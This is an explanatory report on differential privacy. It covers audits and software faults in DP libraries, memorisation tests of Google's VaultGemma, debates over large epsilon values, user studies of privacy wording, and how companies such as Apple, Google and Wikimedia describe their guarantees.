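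Dorseuil and colleagues repeated several earlier audits with valid statistics. The table shows their best valid lower limits for the one-run method, for a 2020 audit by Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, and for a 2023 audit by Milad Nasr and colleagues:

| Audit | What the auditor sees | Proven ε = 1 | Proven ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, many runs | The final model | 0.20 | 1.1 |
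| Steinke and colleagues, one run | Every training step | 0.36 | 3.1 |
| Nasr and colleagues, many runs | Every training step | 0.04 | 5.4 |

The correction lowered the one-run figures by 34% at ε = 1 and 13% at ε = 8. The largest change was in the 2023 audit at ε = 1, where the original method gave 0.54.

The last column shows that an auditor who watches every step of training can confirm an ε of at least 5.4 when the proven value is 8, so the proven value is not just a result of cautious mathematics. An ε of 5.4 allows a 50% suspicion to grow to 99.5%. In the 2020 audit, an auditor with only the final model confirmed just 1.1, which allows a 50% suspicion to reach 75%. That low figure may partly reflect a weak attack. Annamalai and De Cristofaro, whose audit Dorseuil's team also repeated, came close to the proven limit with only the final model by starting training from deliberately bad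 weights.

### Faulty software

A privacy proof applies only if the software meets its assumptions. The usual proof for DP-SGD, the standard method of private training, assumes that each training example is included in each step at random. Some developers instead shuffle the data and work through it in order, but report the ε calculated for random sampling. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) describes audits of how this substitution affects leakage.

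Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, audited 12 open-source libraries and found 13 privacy violations. Their tool runs a program on one dataset and records every noisy result. It then runs the program again with one person's record added or removed, and feeds it the same noisy results. Only the noise is supposed to hide a person, so if anything else in the program changes, private data has leaked. The tool also checks whether the value entering each noise step changed by more than the program claims it can. It needs neither an attack nor many training runs, and it shows the developer where the fault is.

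Most of the faults were ordinary programming mistakes:

- SmartNoise limited extreme values before calculating how several columns of data vary together, but then did the calculation on the original values. One person with a huge income could change the result by far more than the noise could hide.
- Diffprivlib's linear regression set the noise for a squared value from the lowest possible value and ignored the highest. For ages between 0 and 100, the lowest value squared is 0, so it added no noise.
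- The MOSTLY AI engine could run two private procedures on the same column and count only one of them, so a reported ε of 1 could really be 2.
- Opacus, a library for training private neural networks, used the exact size of the dataset, which its own guarantee treats as secret. This matters mainly for small datasets. Someone had reported a similar problem more than two years earlier.

A wrong formula in SmartNoise's tool for database queries made it overstate how much of the privacy budget an analyst had used. The error didn't weaken privacy, but an analyst who trusted the tool would have added more noise than necessary or stopped querying too early.

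Cebere and colleagues found no violations in several other libraries, including JAX Privacy and TensorFlow Privacy. But a library that passes may still contain faults their tool can't detect, and they stopped examining each piece of software once they found a fault. Some developers now build audits into their software. Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* describes tools that calculate audit results at each step of training.

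### VaultGemma's protection

Google used JAX Privacy to train VaultGemma, the language model with a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. To dilute the noise, Google averaged about half a million sequences at each of 100,000 steps, using 2,048 chips. Google's announcement of *VaultGemma* advises developers to train a much smaller model with much larger batches than they would without privacy. This is how four of its test scores compare with those of the non-private Gemma 3 1B and the 2019 model GPT-2, in per cent:

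| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 | about 25 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 | 25 |
| Social situations (SIQA) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported | 33 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 | about 0 |

VaultGemma completed none of the training passages in Google's own memorisation test. But Google picked the passages at random, and most passages in a huge collection of web text probably appear only once. Language models rarely memorise such passages even when trained without differential privacy, so the result may be weak evidence that the noise prevented memorisation.

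Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, therefore chose passages that appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. They gave each model the first half of 14,460 such passages:

| Model | Continued exactly |
|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% |

With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's memorisation rate rose to 9.8% and Gemma 2's to 13.6%, so private training reduced memorisation by about 30% on this test. Even that estimate is uncertain, because Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same data, is twice VaultGemma's size, and Llama, which is the same size, was trained on different data.

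The result doesn't break the guarantee, which covers one sequence at a time and so is weaker for repeated text. Google's announcement states that VaultGemma can provide a fact that appears in many training sequences. Its *VaultGemma* product page describes the training less carefully, as a way "to prevent memorization and leaking of training data examples".

Repeated text is often harmless. The passages that VaultGemma completed included standard computer code copied by thousands of websites and apps. But a person's address can be repeated too. Diwan and colleagues also asked VaultGemma 200 questions, such as how to reach someone with a common first name, and two answers matched the details of real people. They note that this doesn't prove memorisation, because they couldn't search the training data. A model that invents plausible contact details for common names will sometimes be right by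 chance.

For data that belongs to identifiable users, Google recommends a guarantee for each user instead of each sequence. Its more recent work is on adapting models to a company's own data. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) presents a method for fine-tuning Gemma models privately, which protects the company's dataset from extraction.

### Whether a large ε means anything

*The Limits of Differential Privacy* (Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, *Communications of the ACM*, 2021) argues against large privacy budgets, meaning large values of ε. Differential privacy is supposed to make any one person's record unnoticeable, and Dwork and Roth's textbook associates a meaningful guarantee with an ε of at most 1. Noise at that level often ruins a model, so developers raise ε until the model works, but they still lose accuracy. In Abadi and colleagues' 2016 experiments, accuracy on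 a standard image test fell from 86% to 73% at ε = 8 and 67% at ε = 2. On this view, developers give up accuracy for a meaningless guarantee.

Whether the guarantee is meaningful depends on what the attacker wants to learn. At ε = 8, someone who already half suspects that a neighbour is in a cancer dataset can become almost certain, so Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues are right about this attacker. But an attacker trying to guess a random six-digit code that appears in one training record starts with a one-in-a-million chance, which can rise only about 3,000-fold, to 0.3%, plus a negligible δ. This limit is proven for all attackers. It is also why the worst-case limits on reconstruction in Ziller's study stayed low at ε = 8 for the large dataset. At ε = 20 the odds can rise by a factor of 485 million, so the guarantee no longer protects the six-digit code either.

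Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues also object that Abadi's team used a δ of about 1/n, where n is the number of records, which is large enough to permit publishing someone's entire record. VaultGemma's δ of 1.1 in ten billion is also about 1/n, since its 13 trillion training tokens make roughly 13 billion sequences. The objection is weaker for DP-SGD than for differential privacy in general, because bell-curve noise never publishes a record outright and the same trained model also satisfies a smaller δ with a somewhat larger ε. But a buyer who knows only ε and δ can't tell which kind of procedure produced them, so the usual advice to keep δ far below 1/n still makes sense.

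Another objection is that privacy losses add up when an organisation uses the same people's data repeatedly. When a phone or a hospital contributes to hundreds of rounds of joint training, ε can reach 50 or 100. The guarantee may also cover only one record at a time, even though all the records on a phone concern its owner. Both objections are valid, and the second applies to the X-ray models and VaultGemma. But repeated use leaks information under any method, and differential privacy at least provides a way to track the total loss.

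Cyffers, writing in November 2025, defends ε by comparing it with older methods. The risk a release creates is hard to measure because it depends on what attackers already know and what they could do with the answer. Older methods don't address this question. For example, k-anonymity makes every record look the same as at least k − 1 others, but applying it twice to the same data can make people identifiable again. Netflix removed names from a set of film ratings, but researchers identified some of the customers by comparing it with public reviews. Cyffers argues that any sound alternative should either translate into differential privacy or come with an explanation of why it can't.

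Rival methods do share the difficulty, which is a reason to prefer a method with a known ε to one without. But this doesn't help determine whether ε = 8 is small enough for a particular hospital. Cyffers also warns that treating a small ε as the goal encourages developers to manipulate it, for example by pretraining without privacy on public images that overlap with the private ones.

If a large ε guarantees little, a developer may conclude that a simpler defence would do as well. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues don't claim this about trained models, but they do argue that differential privacy can't replace all the older methods. They also note that a Facebook dataset protected by removing identifiers and grouping people was more useful to researchers than its later, noisy version. Some evidence supports simpler defences for models too. Larger batches stopped most of the reconstructions in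 Ziller's study, and newer Gemma models trained without differential privacy memorise less than older ones because Google changed how it designs and trains them.

Attacks provide the only evidence that those defences work. An auditor can test a model trained without noise and report a lower limit on its leakage, but cannot establish an upper limit. If a better attack appears after a developer has released a model's weights, nobody can withdraw them. Training with tiny amounts of noise leaves the same problem. At ε = 1 billion, the formal guarantee for Ziller's models is too weak to be useful, so the evidence that patients are protected comes only from the attacks researchers have tried.

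## Surveys and experiments on how people respond to privacy promises

Most people who share data see only a sentence or two about privacy in an app or a privacy policy, not an audit or the value of ε. A company can write those sentences without mentioning that its noise is too small to protect anyone, which critics call privacy theatre. Despite critics' fears, experiments have mostly found little sign that this persuades people to share data they would otherwise keep. But common descriptions of differential privacy do give people false ideas about who can see their data.

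### Browsing histories and a hidden ε

Smart, Sood and Vaccaro (2022), in *Understanding Risks of Privacy Theater with Differential Privacy*, tested the fear directly. They told 308 adults, roughly representative of the US population, that a script would check which of 200 websites they had visited in the past year. Before sending the 200 yes-or-no answers, the script would switch some of them at random, so the protection followed the local model. The researchers used three levels of protection. The last column shows how sure an attacker who starts at 50% could become that someone visited a particular site, after seeing a "yes" for it:

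| Protection | Chance of switching each answer | Answers switched out of 200 | ε | Attacker's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 49% | about 98 | 9 | 51% |
| Medium | 25% | about 50 | 220 | 75% |
| Weak | 1% | about 2 | 920 | 99% |

The strong setting has an ε of 9 only because the privacy losses from 200 answers add up. At ε = 920, the researchers would have received an almost exact record.

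Each participant read one of three explanations. One came from an Uber blog post that praises differential privacy but leaves out ε. Another, adapted from an Apple document, gave the value of ε without explaining it. The researchers wrote the third, which told people how many of their 200 answers would change. If vague wording misleads people, those offered the weak protection should have shared more after reading Uber's text than after reading the researchers' explanation.

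The researchers asked participants about sharing twice, once before any mention of protection and once after the explanation. The second question looked like a real request, and anyone who agreed watched a progress bar that seemed to upload their history. The researchers collected nothing and told participants so at the end.

Neither the explanation nor ε had a statistically significant effect on sharing. Before hearing of any protection, 64% were willing to share, and 76% of all participants gave the same answer both times. Of the 73 who changed their minds, more went from yes to no than from no to yes. Some of them may have been reacting to the upload, which one participant called "a little daunting", rather than to the explanation.

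One result did fit the fear of privacy theatre. Of the nine people who were unwilling at first and then read the plain explanation of the weak protection, none agreed to share. Because this group was so small, the researchers repeated the experiment with 1,505 people. The larger study again found no effect, even among those who had first refused (Smart, 2024, *Understanding and Improving Privacy Communication*).

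The participants' reasons help explain this. Among the 308 people and an earlier group of 365, reasons for sharing included having nothing to hide (82 people), wanting to help the researchers (66) and trusting them or the survey company (46). Only 40 mentioned trusting the privacy protection. In the earlier group, some thought they had to share to get paid, and one wrote, "I need money badly so it's worth the weird risk". The researchers then made clear that payment didn't depend on sharing.

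These experiments can rule out a large effect, but not a small one. The 1,505 participants formed nine groups of about 167. By a rough calculation, a true difference of 10 percentage points between two groups would have been statistically significant only about half the time. If a misleading explanation raised sharing by 3 points, a company that asked 10 million users would get 300,000 more browsing histories. Smart and colleagues acknowledge that small effects matter at that scale. Their participants also knew that university researchers would receive the data, and people may be warier of a company.

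### Who people think can see their data

A privacy promise can mislead people who would have shared anyway, because they may share under a false belief. Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021), in *I need a better description*, surveyed 2,424 Americans about two imagined requests, one for their salary and one for their medical records. They asked half of them which kinds of exposure they would want to understand before deciding. The table compares the answers with what differential privacy typically prevents:

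| Who might learn the information | People who wanted to know | Central model prevents it | Local model prevents it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another organisation that receives the data | 60% | No | Yes |
| The organisation collecting it | 55% | No | Yes |
| Hackers | 52% | No | Yes |
| A data analyst at the organisation | 44% | No | Yes |
| Readers of published charts | 41% | Yes | Yes |
| Police with a court order | 40% | No | Yes |

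The central model therefore prevents only one of the six, and it was among those that concerned the fewest people.

Removing a risk that people cared about made them more willing to share. Among people concerned about hackers, the odds of sharing were three times as high for those who learned that there was no risk of a hack as for those who learned that the risk was high. If 40% of those who learned that the risk was high agreed to share, about 66% of those who learned that there was no risk would agree. For published charts, the odds were about 1.5 times as high, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from no effect.

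The researchers then collected 76 descriptions of differential privacy from companies, news outlets and academic work, and wrote or chose six that represented the main types. They showed one of these, or none, to each of the remaining 1,208 people. Every description made people expect more protection against at least one kind of exposure. The most reassuring one, which promised that people "incur almost no risk by joining the dataset", multiplied the odds of believing that hackers couldn't get the information by 2.6, and also raised confidence that police and other organisations couldn't. These beliefs are false for a typical central system, which keeps everyone's true records. Most of the 76 descriptions did not distinguish between the local and central models.

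Yet none of the six descriptions significantly increased willingness to share. Cummings and colleagues suggest that the description people read often addressed a risk they didn't care about. For example, someone worried about data being passed to other organisations gains little from a description that makes hacking seem less likely.

People also misunderstand the local model, but here they underestimate the protection. In Smart's two surveys, 59% of participants realised that an attacker who stole the answers couldn't be certain which sites a person had visited. Only 29% in the first survey and 39% in the second realised that the same was true of the researchers. Most people expect privacy technology to keep strangers out and are unfamiliar with the idea of hiding data from the people who asked for it. Participants still rated their own understanding highly, although most of those in the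 first survey got no more than one of four questions right.

Better explanations can correct some of these beliefs. In *Models Matter*, Smart, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2024) tested labels, similar to food nutrition labels, that list the consequences of sharing data under each privacy model. The labels were promising for giving people accurate expectations, but describing how the noise works was not enough. Adding a short description of the process to the label increased trust.

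### Explaining ε as odds

People who know who can see the data still need to understand ε to judge how strong the protection is. In *What Are the Chances?*, Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues (2023) tried to explain ε without using the number. They asked 963 Americans to imagine an employee who wants to tell the company that their manager doesn't support them. The company adds Laplace noise to the number of complaints before reporting it to the manager. In the worst case, the manager knows that everyone else on the team is satisfied, so the true count is 1 if the employee complains and 0 if not.

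The manager's best guess is that the employee complained whenever the noisy count is above one half. The researchers calculated how often that would happen and presented the results as frequencies:

| ε | Reports out of 100 that suggest a complaint, if the employee stays silent | If the employee complains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48 | 52 |
| 0.5 | 39 | 61 |
| 2 | 18 | 82 |
| 4 | 7 | 93 |

At ε = 0.1, complaining hardly changes what the manager will think. At ε = 4, it almost certainly gives the employee away.

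Some participants read these figures as text, and others also saw them as rows of coloured icons. A third group instead saw five sample noisy reports for each choice. To test comprehension, the researchers asked whether complaining made the manager more likely to suspect the employee, and whether it more than doubled the likelihood. Compared with the sample reports, the odds of a higher score were 4.7 times as great with text alone and 7.6 times as great with text and icons. People with better number skills also scored higher. Franzen, von Voigt and colleagues (2022), in *Am I Private and If so, how Many?*, likewise found that number skills affected how well some explanations of the guarantee worked.

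Participants were also less willing to share their data when the protection was weaker. Each increase of 1 in ε cut the odds of sharing by about 19%, so if 60% were willing at ε = 0.1, about 40% would be willing at ε = 4. Informed people should respond this way, and the result suggests that indifference to ε in other studies comes partly from poor explanations.

But the sample reports, which people understood worst, persuaded the most people to share. Compared with a standard description that omitted ε, the odds of sharing were about twice as high with either version of the frequencies and nearly four times as high with the sample reports. The sample reports contained fractions and negative numbers, which may have made the protection look stronger than it was. A company that chose its wording by how many users agreed to share would pick the sample reports.

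### Why the studies disagree

Nanayakkara's participants responded to ε and Smart's did not, probably because Nanayakkara's had more to lose. Over 75% of them were concerned about the imagined manager, who might retaliate by giving them extra work or trying to get them fired. Most of Smart's participants were willing to give their browsing history to a university with no protection, so a better guarantee could persuade only the minority who had refused. Nanayakkara's study also measured what people said they would do in a story, while Smart's measured what people did when they believed they were sending real data. Earlier research found that people disclose more than they predict, and that their sense of risk affects their intentions more than their actions. Surveys of intentions may therefore exaggerate how much privacy explanations matter.

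Studies also differ in whether they make sure people understand the promise. In *Towards Effective Differential Privacy Communication for Users' Data Sharing Decision and Comprehension*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2020) found that descriptions of differential privacy made people more willing to give sensitive information to a health app. They used longer explanations than Cummings's team and excluded anyone who failed the comprehension questions twice, so their result applies to people who have learned what the guarantee means. A typical app user is probably closer to the people Cummings's result applies to, who glance at a sentence about the guarantee.

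Route Fifty's *People want data privacy but don't always know what they're getting* (2020) describes a survey in which Americans were about twice as likely to share data after a promise of differential privacy, however it was worded. This conflicts less with Cummings's 2021 results than it seems to, because her survey was too small to rule out a doubling of the odds for two of its six descriptions.

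Privacy has a clearer effect when people compare paid offers. *Investigating the impact of differential privacy obfuscation on users' data disclosure decisions* (2025) first asked people to choose between hypothetical offers with different privacy levels, then confirmed the results with 146 people who disclosed real data for payment. According to the summary *New paper accepted to Decision Support Systems*, each extra unit of protection lowered the payment people demanded by about 8%, for example from $10.00 to $9.20. Money still influenced choices more than privacy did, and people accepted smaller real payments than their hypothetical answers implied. A company that pays for data could therefore save money by offering stronger protection. But most apps don't pay, and their users see a single request with nothing to compare it to.

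### Health records and chatbots

Recent work on medical data supports the finding that privacy promises alone persuade few people. Wang (2026), in *The Role of Privacy Guarantees in Voluntary Donation of Private Health Data*, asked 494 Americans whether they would donate medical data for research. Guarantees such as anonymisation, an expiry date for the data, and limits on who could use it and for what purpose did not significantly increase willingness to donate. Other factors did matter, such as whether the recipient was a nonprofit. The guarantees tested were general, so the result applies only indirectly to differential privacy.

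In Germany too, people's willingness to share data depended on the recipient. *Health data sharing in Germany* reports that about 57% of respondents would share health data for research with health insurers, 43% with public research institutions and 29% with private ones, while 66% would refuse to share it with technology companies. A hospital and a technology company could get very different responses even if they offered the same ε.

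People make similar distinctions with AI systems. Participants in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) were willing to let a chatbot use their past chats in exchange for more personalized answers, but not their email, search history or device data. The survey didn't offer them a privacy guarantee, so it can't show whether differential privacy would change their minds.

Private AI systems also give less accurate results, and a promise of privacy may not be enough if the product becomes hard to use. *Aligning Language Models for Differentially Private Text Generation* (2026) reports a study in which 294 people chose the most acceptable of several privacy-protected versions of a text, weighing privacy against readability. The study measures whether people accept the loss of quality, which surveys about data sharing do not measure.

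### Users and institutions

A privacy guarantee can increase data collection without changing any user's mind, because users make few of the decisions that determine how much an organisation collects. Managers decide what to collect and whether collection is on by default, and lawyers, ethics boards and regulators decide whether to allow it.

Suppose a company asks 10 million users for their browsing histories. If they respond as Smart's participants first did, about 3.6 million will refuse. If a regulator accepts differential privacy as a reason to allow collection by default, the company will also get the histories of those among the 3.6 million who don't find the setting and turn it off. The same problem arises with chatbots now that companies build them into phones and operating systems, because the default settings may give an assistant access to email and files that people said they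 wouldn't share.

Officials may also find a guarantee more persuasive than users do. A user who distrusts a company can refuse without giving a reason, but a regulator has to justify a decision in writing and can cite a mathematical proof. Cummings and Sarathy (2024), in *Centering Policy and Practice*, write that many experts consider differential privacy the "gold standard" for analysing data privately. An official who knows this but can't tell whether ε = 920 is weaker than ε = 9 could be easier to mislead than a user who ignores the promise. None of these experiments tested officials or managers, so this argument is plausible but lacks experimental support.

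The Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census without each person's consent. The law required people to respond, so the Bureau did not need a privacy guarantee to persuade them. It did ask the public for feedback on its trial data. After data users complained about errors, it raised ε, which weakened the guarantee for everyone in the census, including people who had not commented.

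## Privacy guarantees used to defend data collection

A company that adopts differential privacy also writes the description that users, reporters and officials rely on, and it can mislead them in four ways without stating anything false. Its ε may be too large to limit what anyone could learn. It may publish an ε without explaining what the number covers or when the privacy budget resets. It may add noise at one step and keep exact data elsewhere. Or its guarantee may be sound but not address people's reasons for objecting to the collection. All four have happened in real deployments. It is harder to tell whether such guarantees have won approval for data collection that someone would otherwise have stopped.

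### Apple's daily budgets

In June 2016 Apple announced that its devices would add noise to some usage data before sending it, so that even Apple couldn't see what any one person had done. It did not publish ε. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, worked out the values by decompiling the Mac software, reading its configuration files and testing changes to the settings. Each item had an ε of 1 or 2, a normal value in research, but a device could send several items a day. The daily limits on ε were 4 for new words, 1 for emoji, 1 for search hints and 10 for links into apps, a total of 16. Macs didn't yet collect the links, so their actual limit was 6. On iPhones, which ran a slightly older configuration, the limit was 14.

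The privacy budget refilled every day, and unused amounts carried over. If someone typed no emoji for 20 days and then typed two in each of ten languages, the device would send all 20 within two days. The total had no cap, so at 16 a day it could reach 5,840 after a year. Tang and colleagues found that the daily limit had risen by at least 29 in a test version of iOS 11.

Apple later published its settings in its *Differential Privacy Overview*, which lists an ε for each contribution and the number of contributions a device may make per day. Multiplying the two gives the daily ε in the first column below, based on a copy of the overview archived in 2022. The second column comes from Ted's *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, which also draws on a longer Apple paper.

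| Data | ε per day, archived overview | ε per day, Ted's list |
|---|---|---|
| New words typed | 8 | 16 |
| Emoji | 4 | 4 |
| Search suggestions | 8 | 8 |
| Types of health data edited | 2 | 2 |
| Websites that drain the battery or crash | 8 | 8 |
| Websites that play video automatically | 8 | 16 |
| Total | 38 | 54 |

Whether these budgets are too large depends on the secret. If an attacker initially thinks all 3,790 emoji are equally likely, one report at ε = 4 can make the attacker at most 1.4% sure which one the person typed. If the person sends the same emoji on three days and the attacker can link the reports, the maximum rises to 98%. Apple says that it attaches no identifier to the reports and doesn't store IP addresses, which would prevent such linking, but this is a promise about Apple's conduct and isn't backed by a proof. For a yes-or-no secret, such as whether someone records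 a certain type of health data, a single report at ε = 2 can raise an attacker's suspicion from 10% to 45%.

Other companies' budgets are larger relative to what they protect. LinkedIn lets marketers query data about members who engage with their content. Each query has an ε of only 0.15 per member, but one analyst's queries can add up to 34.9 a month, and three analysts who pooled their answers could reach 105. LinkedIn makes this harder to exploit by returning the same noisy answer when a query is repeated on the same day. According to Ted, LinkedIn reports an ε "in the hundreds" for its post statistics, and so does Google for a text-selection feature on Android. At ε = 100, the odds can grow by a factor with 44 digits. Neither company hid this, but a user who heard only that the feature had differential privacy would not know how little it guaranteed.

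### Numbers without a unit

Ted's main list includes only projects that publish both ε and the unit of privacy. He lists another 15 that mention differential privacy but leave out information needed to judge the guarantee. For example, Apple reports ε = 1 for learning which scenes people photograph but doesn't specify the unit. If the unit is one photo, the bound for a person who contributes 100 photos is ε = 100. Microsoft reports ε = 4 for a tool that proposes replies to messages, also without a unit, although a separate Microsoft post suggests that the figure covers each user's data for six months. According to Ted, the Census Bureau's gridded environmental data has no formal guarantee, although its noise is modelled on differential privacy.

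The reset period matters as much as the unit. Ted compares a system with ε = 0.2 per day and one with ε = 3 per month. The first protects any single day better, but its ε can add up to 6 over 30 days, so the second protects a month-long habit better. Readers need to know the reset period to tell which system better protects a particular secret.

An unstated unit can mislead experts too. A paper based on movement data that Google shared with researchers reported ε = 0.66. This value covered only whether a person travelled between two particular areas, each of about 1.3 square kilometres, in a given week. Someone who goes from home to work, back home, to a gym and home again makes four such trips, so the weekly bound is 2.64, and after a year of the same routine it is 137. Other researchers pointed out that readers could mistake 0.66 for a guarantee covering each person, and the original team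 published a clarification.

Schneider, Bailie and Iacobucci (2025) explain in *Why Data Anonymization Has Not Taken Off* why the label "differential privacy" alone carries so little information. An organisation has to choose which data to cover, what unit to protect, which variables to protect, how to measure privacy loss, and how much to allow. Researchers have defined more than 200 variants, and companies advertise them all under the same name. Some companies don't disclose their choices, and Schneider and colleagues argue that nobody can assume any protection in those cases.

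Apple's recent AI work has this problem. MacRumors' *Here's How Apple is Working to Improve Apple Intelligence* (2025) reports that Apple's focus on privacy had made it hard to gather enough data for its language models. In April 2025 Apple described two ways of learning from people who agree to share device analytics. For Genmoji, which generates custom emoji from written requests, it asks randomly chosen devices whether they have seen a particular piece of a request. Some devices answer truthfully and others give a random answer. Its method for emails is more elaborate:

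1. Apple has a language model write many artificial emails on different topics.
2. It turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures features such as topic, language and length, and sends these to some users' devices.
3. Each device compares them with a small sample of the user's recent emails and picks the closest match.
4. The device reports its choice with noise, and Apple learns which artificial emails people choose most often.
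5. Apple uses the popular ones to train or test its models, or writes variations on them for another round.

Users' emails never leave the device, so Apple's method is much less intrusive than uploading them. Apple also promises "a mathematical guarantee" that it won't discover rare Genmoji requests, and says that hundreds of people must use a term before it can see it. But it doesn't state ε, the privacy unit or a limit on how often it may query the same device. Without these, outsiders can't calculate how well a device is protected, which could differ greatly between one that answers once a month and one that answers 50 times a day.

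The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, shows that an organisation can be specific about its privacy guarantee. Since February 2023 it has published daily counts of how many people in each country read each page, with ε = 0.72 and δ = 0.00001 for each user's reading on one day. For older data, the guarantee instead protects 30 or 300 page views a day, and a technical paper explains the difference. The foundation also reports its privacy loss in the measure the Census Bureau used, so an outsider can work out that a year of daily reading has an ε of about 21, rather than the 263 that comes from adding up the daily values.

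Neither figure guarantees strong privacy over a whole year, but a reader who looks up the same illness every day can find that out. For a one-off release about editors in Russia, the Foundation cut ε from its usual 2 per month to 0.1, presumably because exposure could put them in danger. Even here, "user" may not mean a person. Ted warns that it often means a device or an account, and a person with two devices may have half the protection.

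### Exact data beside the noise

Apple's early reports added noise to their contents but not to their labels. When a device sent a noisy emoji, the report showed exactly which feature and language the record came from. According to Tang and colleagues, this revealed what language a person typed in, and possibly where they lived, to Apple and anyone else who could open the files.

In a newer notice, *iCloud Analytics & Privacy* (2025), Apple says that it analyses data already stored in a user's account, including snippets of email, only after applying "privacy preserving techniques such as differential privacy". The phrase "such as" leaves Apple free to use another method, and the notice gives no privacy parameters. The emails also remain in the account, and as in any central system, noise added to the analysis doesn't protect them from hackers or court orders.

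In *Device Analytics & Privacy* (2025), Apple says that it either doesn't log personal data, protects it with techniques such as differential privacy, or removes it from reports, but it doesn't say which treatment applies to which data. With the user's consent, devices may also send locations, such as where a call ended. Users can inspect the reports on their own devices.

Google's advertising plans are a clear example of using noisy data alongside exact data. Advertisers want to know whether people who saw an advertisement later bought something. They have traditionally used third-party cookies, small files that let a company recognise the same browser on many websites. Google proposed a group of replacements called the Privacy Sandbox. One of them, Attribution Reporting, has the browser itself connect advertisements with purchases. *The Need for a (Research) Sandstorm through the Privacy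 Sandbox* (2025) describes the two kinds of report that Attribution Reporting produces. Event-level reports link one view or click to coarse, noisy information about what the person did next, and summary reports give more detail about groups of people.

The unit of privacy is hard to choose in such a system. *Differentially Private Ad Conversion Measurement* (Delaney, Ilvento and colleagues, 2024), a study by Google researchers, found that the unit interacts with the rule for crediting advertisements. If someone sees advertisement A, then B, and buys the product, a rule that credits the last advertisement seen gives the sale to B. Removing the viewing of B from the data moves the sale to A, so one viewing changes two counts. Noise that covers a change in only one count would make the real ε twice the stated one.

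Google told advertisers in a summary that "aggregation, noise, and encryption are used to protect individual identity", without mentioning ε. At the end of 2023, it made the ε for event-level reports configurable, which gave the companies measuring people a say in how much noise protected them. Chrome also kept third-party cookies, so where a user allowed them, an advertiser could receive a noisy report of a purchase and still record the exact purchase through a cookie.

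In October 2025 Google withdrew Attribution Reporting and most of the other Sandbox technologies, leaving in place the cookies that these private alternatives were meant to replace. Chavez (2025) cited the technologies' low adoption in *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*. The UK's competition authority released Google from its commitments about the project the same day, according to AdExchanger's *Google pulls the plug on Topics, PAAPI and other major Privacy Sandbox*.

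*Attribution Level 1*, a draft W3C web standard for measuring advertisements, has editors from Google, Mozilla and Meta. It acknowledges that combining information from several websites could be "a significant risk" to people's privacy, and proposes to manage it with aggregation and differential privacy. This is more candid than a promise to protect identity, because it tells readers that the system creates a risk.

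### Objections that noise can't answer

Data collection with strong mathematical privacy protections is sometimes disputed on other grounds. Since iOS 18, Apple's Enhanced Visual Search has let people find photos by landmark, even when the photos carry no location. The phone looks for a possible landmark, turns that part of the picture into an embedding, encrypts it and sends it to Apple. Apple's server compares it with a list of landmarks without decrypting it. To reduce computation, the request also indicates which part of the list to search, which could hint at what the photo shows. The phone therefore sends fake requests along with the real one, and a relay run by another company hides the phone's IP address.

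Apple gives Enhanced Visual Search ε = 0.8 and δ = one in a million for each user's photo library. An attacker who starts out 50% sure of something about the library could become only 69% sure. Apple's *About Enhanced Visual Search in Photos*, written for ordinary users, explains the fake requests and says that Apple doesn't store the requests, but it leaves out ε.

Apple switched the feature on by default, and BGR's *Apple Privacy Claims Questioned Over AI That Analyzes Personal Photos Without Opt-In* reports that the software developer Jeff Johnson criticized the lack of consent. The value of ε has no bearing on whether a phone should examine someone's photos and contact a server without asking first. Still, this is a mild case, since Apple can't read what the phone sends and users can turn the feature off.

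Microsoft says it uses differential privacy in Workplace Analytics, which shows managers how their teams use workplace tools, but Ted lists no parameters for it. The main concern, which even a small ε would not remove, is that a manager who sees that a team rarely works after five o'clock can demand longer hours from everyone in it.

### Seeman and Susser's argument

Seeman and Susser (2024), in *Between Privacy and Utility*, explain how such guarantees could come to serve collectors better than the people in the data. They imagine a hospital that lets a technology company analyse patients with a rare genetic disease under differential privacy. A life insurer later combines the published results with consumer spending data and raises the patients' rates. The patients feel betrayed, while the technology company replies that its system worked exactly as promised and that the insurer would have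 drawn similar conclusions anyway. The argument behind the example runs as follows:

1. Differential privacy measures how much risk a release adds for people whose data an organisation already has. It leaves out whether the organisation should have collected the data.
2. The organisation sets ε, decides which questions the data may answer and chooses who may ask them, usually before anyone joins.
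3. Its staff can see exactly how much accuracy they lose by lowering ε, while the harm from raising it stays abstract. They therefore tend to decide how accurate the results must be and then pick the smallest ε that achieves it. If the results are too inaccurate, they raise ε.
4. The people in the data can't express their preferences in ε. Few understand it, and even an expert couldn't judge her own risk without knowing how unusual she is among the people in the database. She can only accept the terms or refuse.
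5. US privacy law relies mainly on informing people and asking for consent. An organisation that has disclosed its method can therefore blame people for accepting the risk.

If all five premises hold, a privacy guarantee can shield an organisation from criticism without giving people much protection. The second and third premises fit the evidence well. Apple and Google chose their own privacy budgets, and the Census Bureau raised ε from 6 to 19.61 after data users complained about errors. No comparably organised group was asking for a smaller ε.

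The fourth premise is partly about bad explanations of ε. In Nanayakkara's experiment, people who saw ε expressed as odds understood it better and were less willing to share their data when ε was high. But people who understand ε still can't negotiate it, so the point about power still holds. The fifth premise is weakest where people have no choice, as in a census, or where the law demands more than consent.

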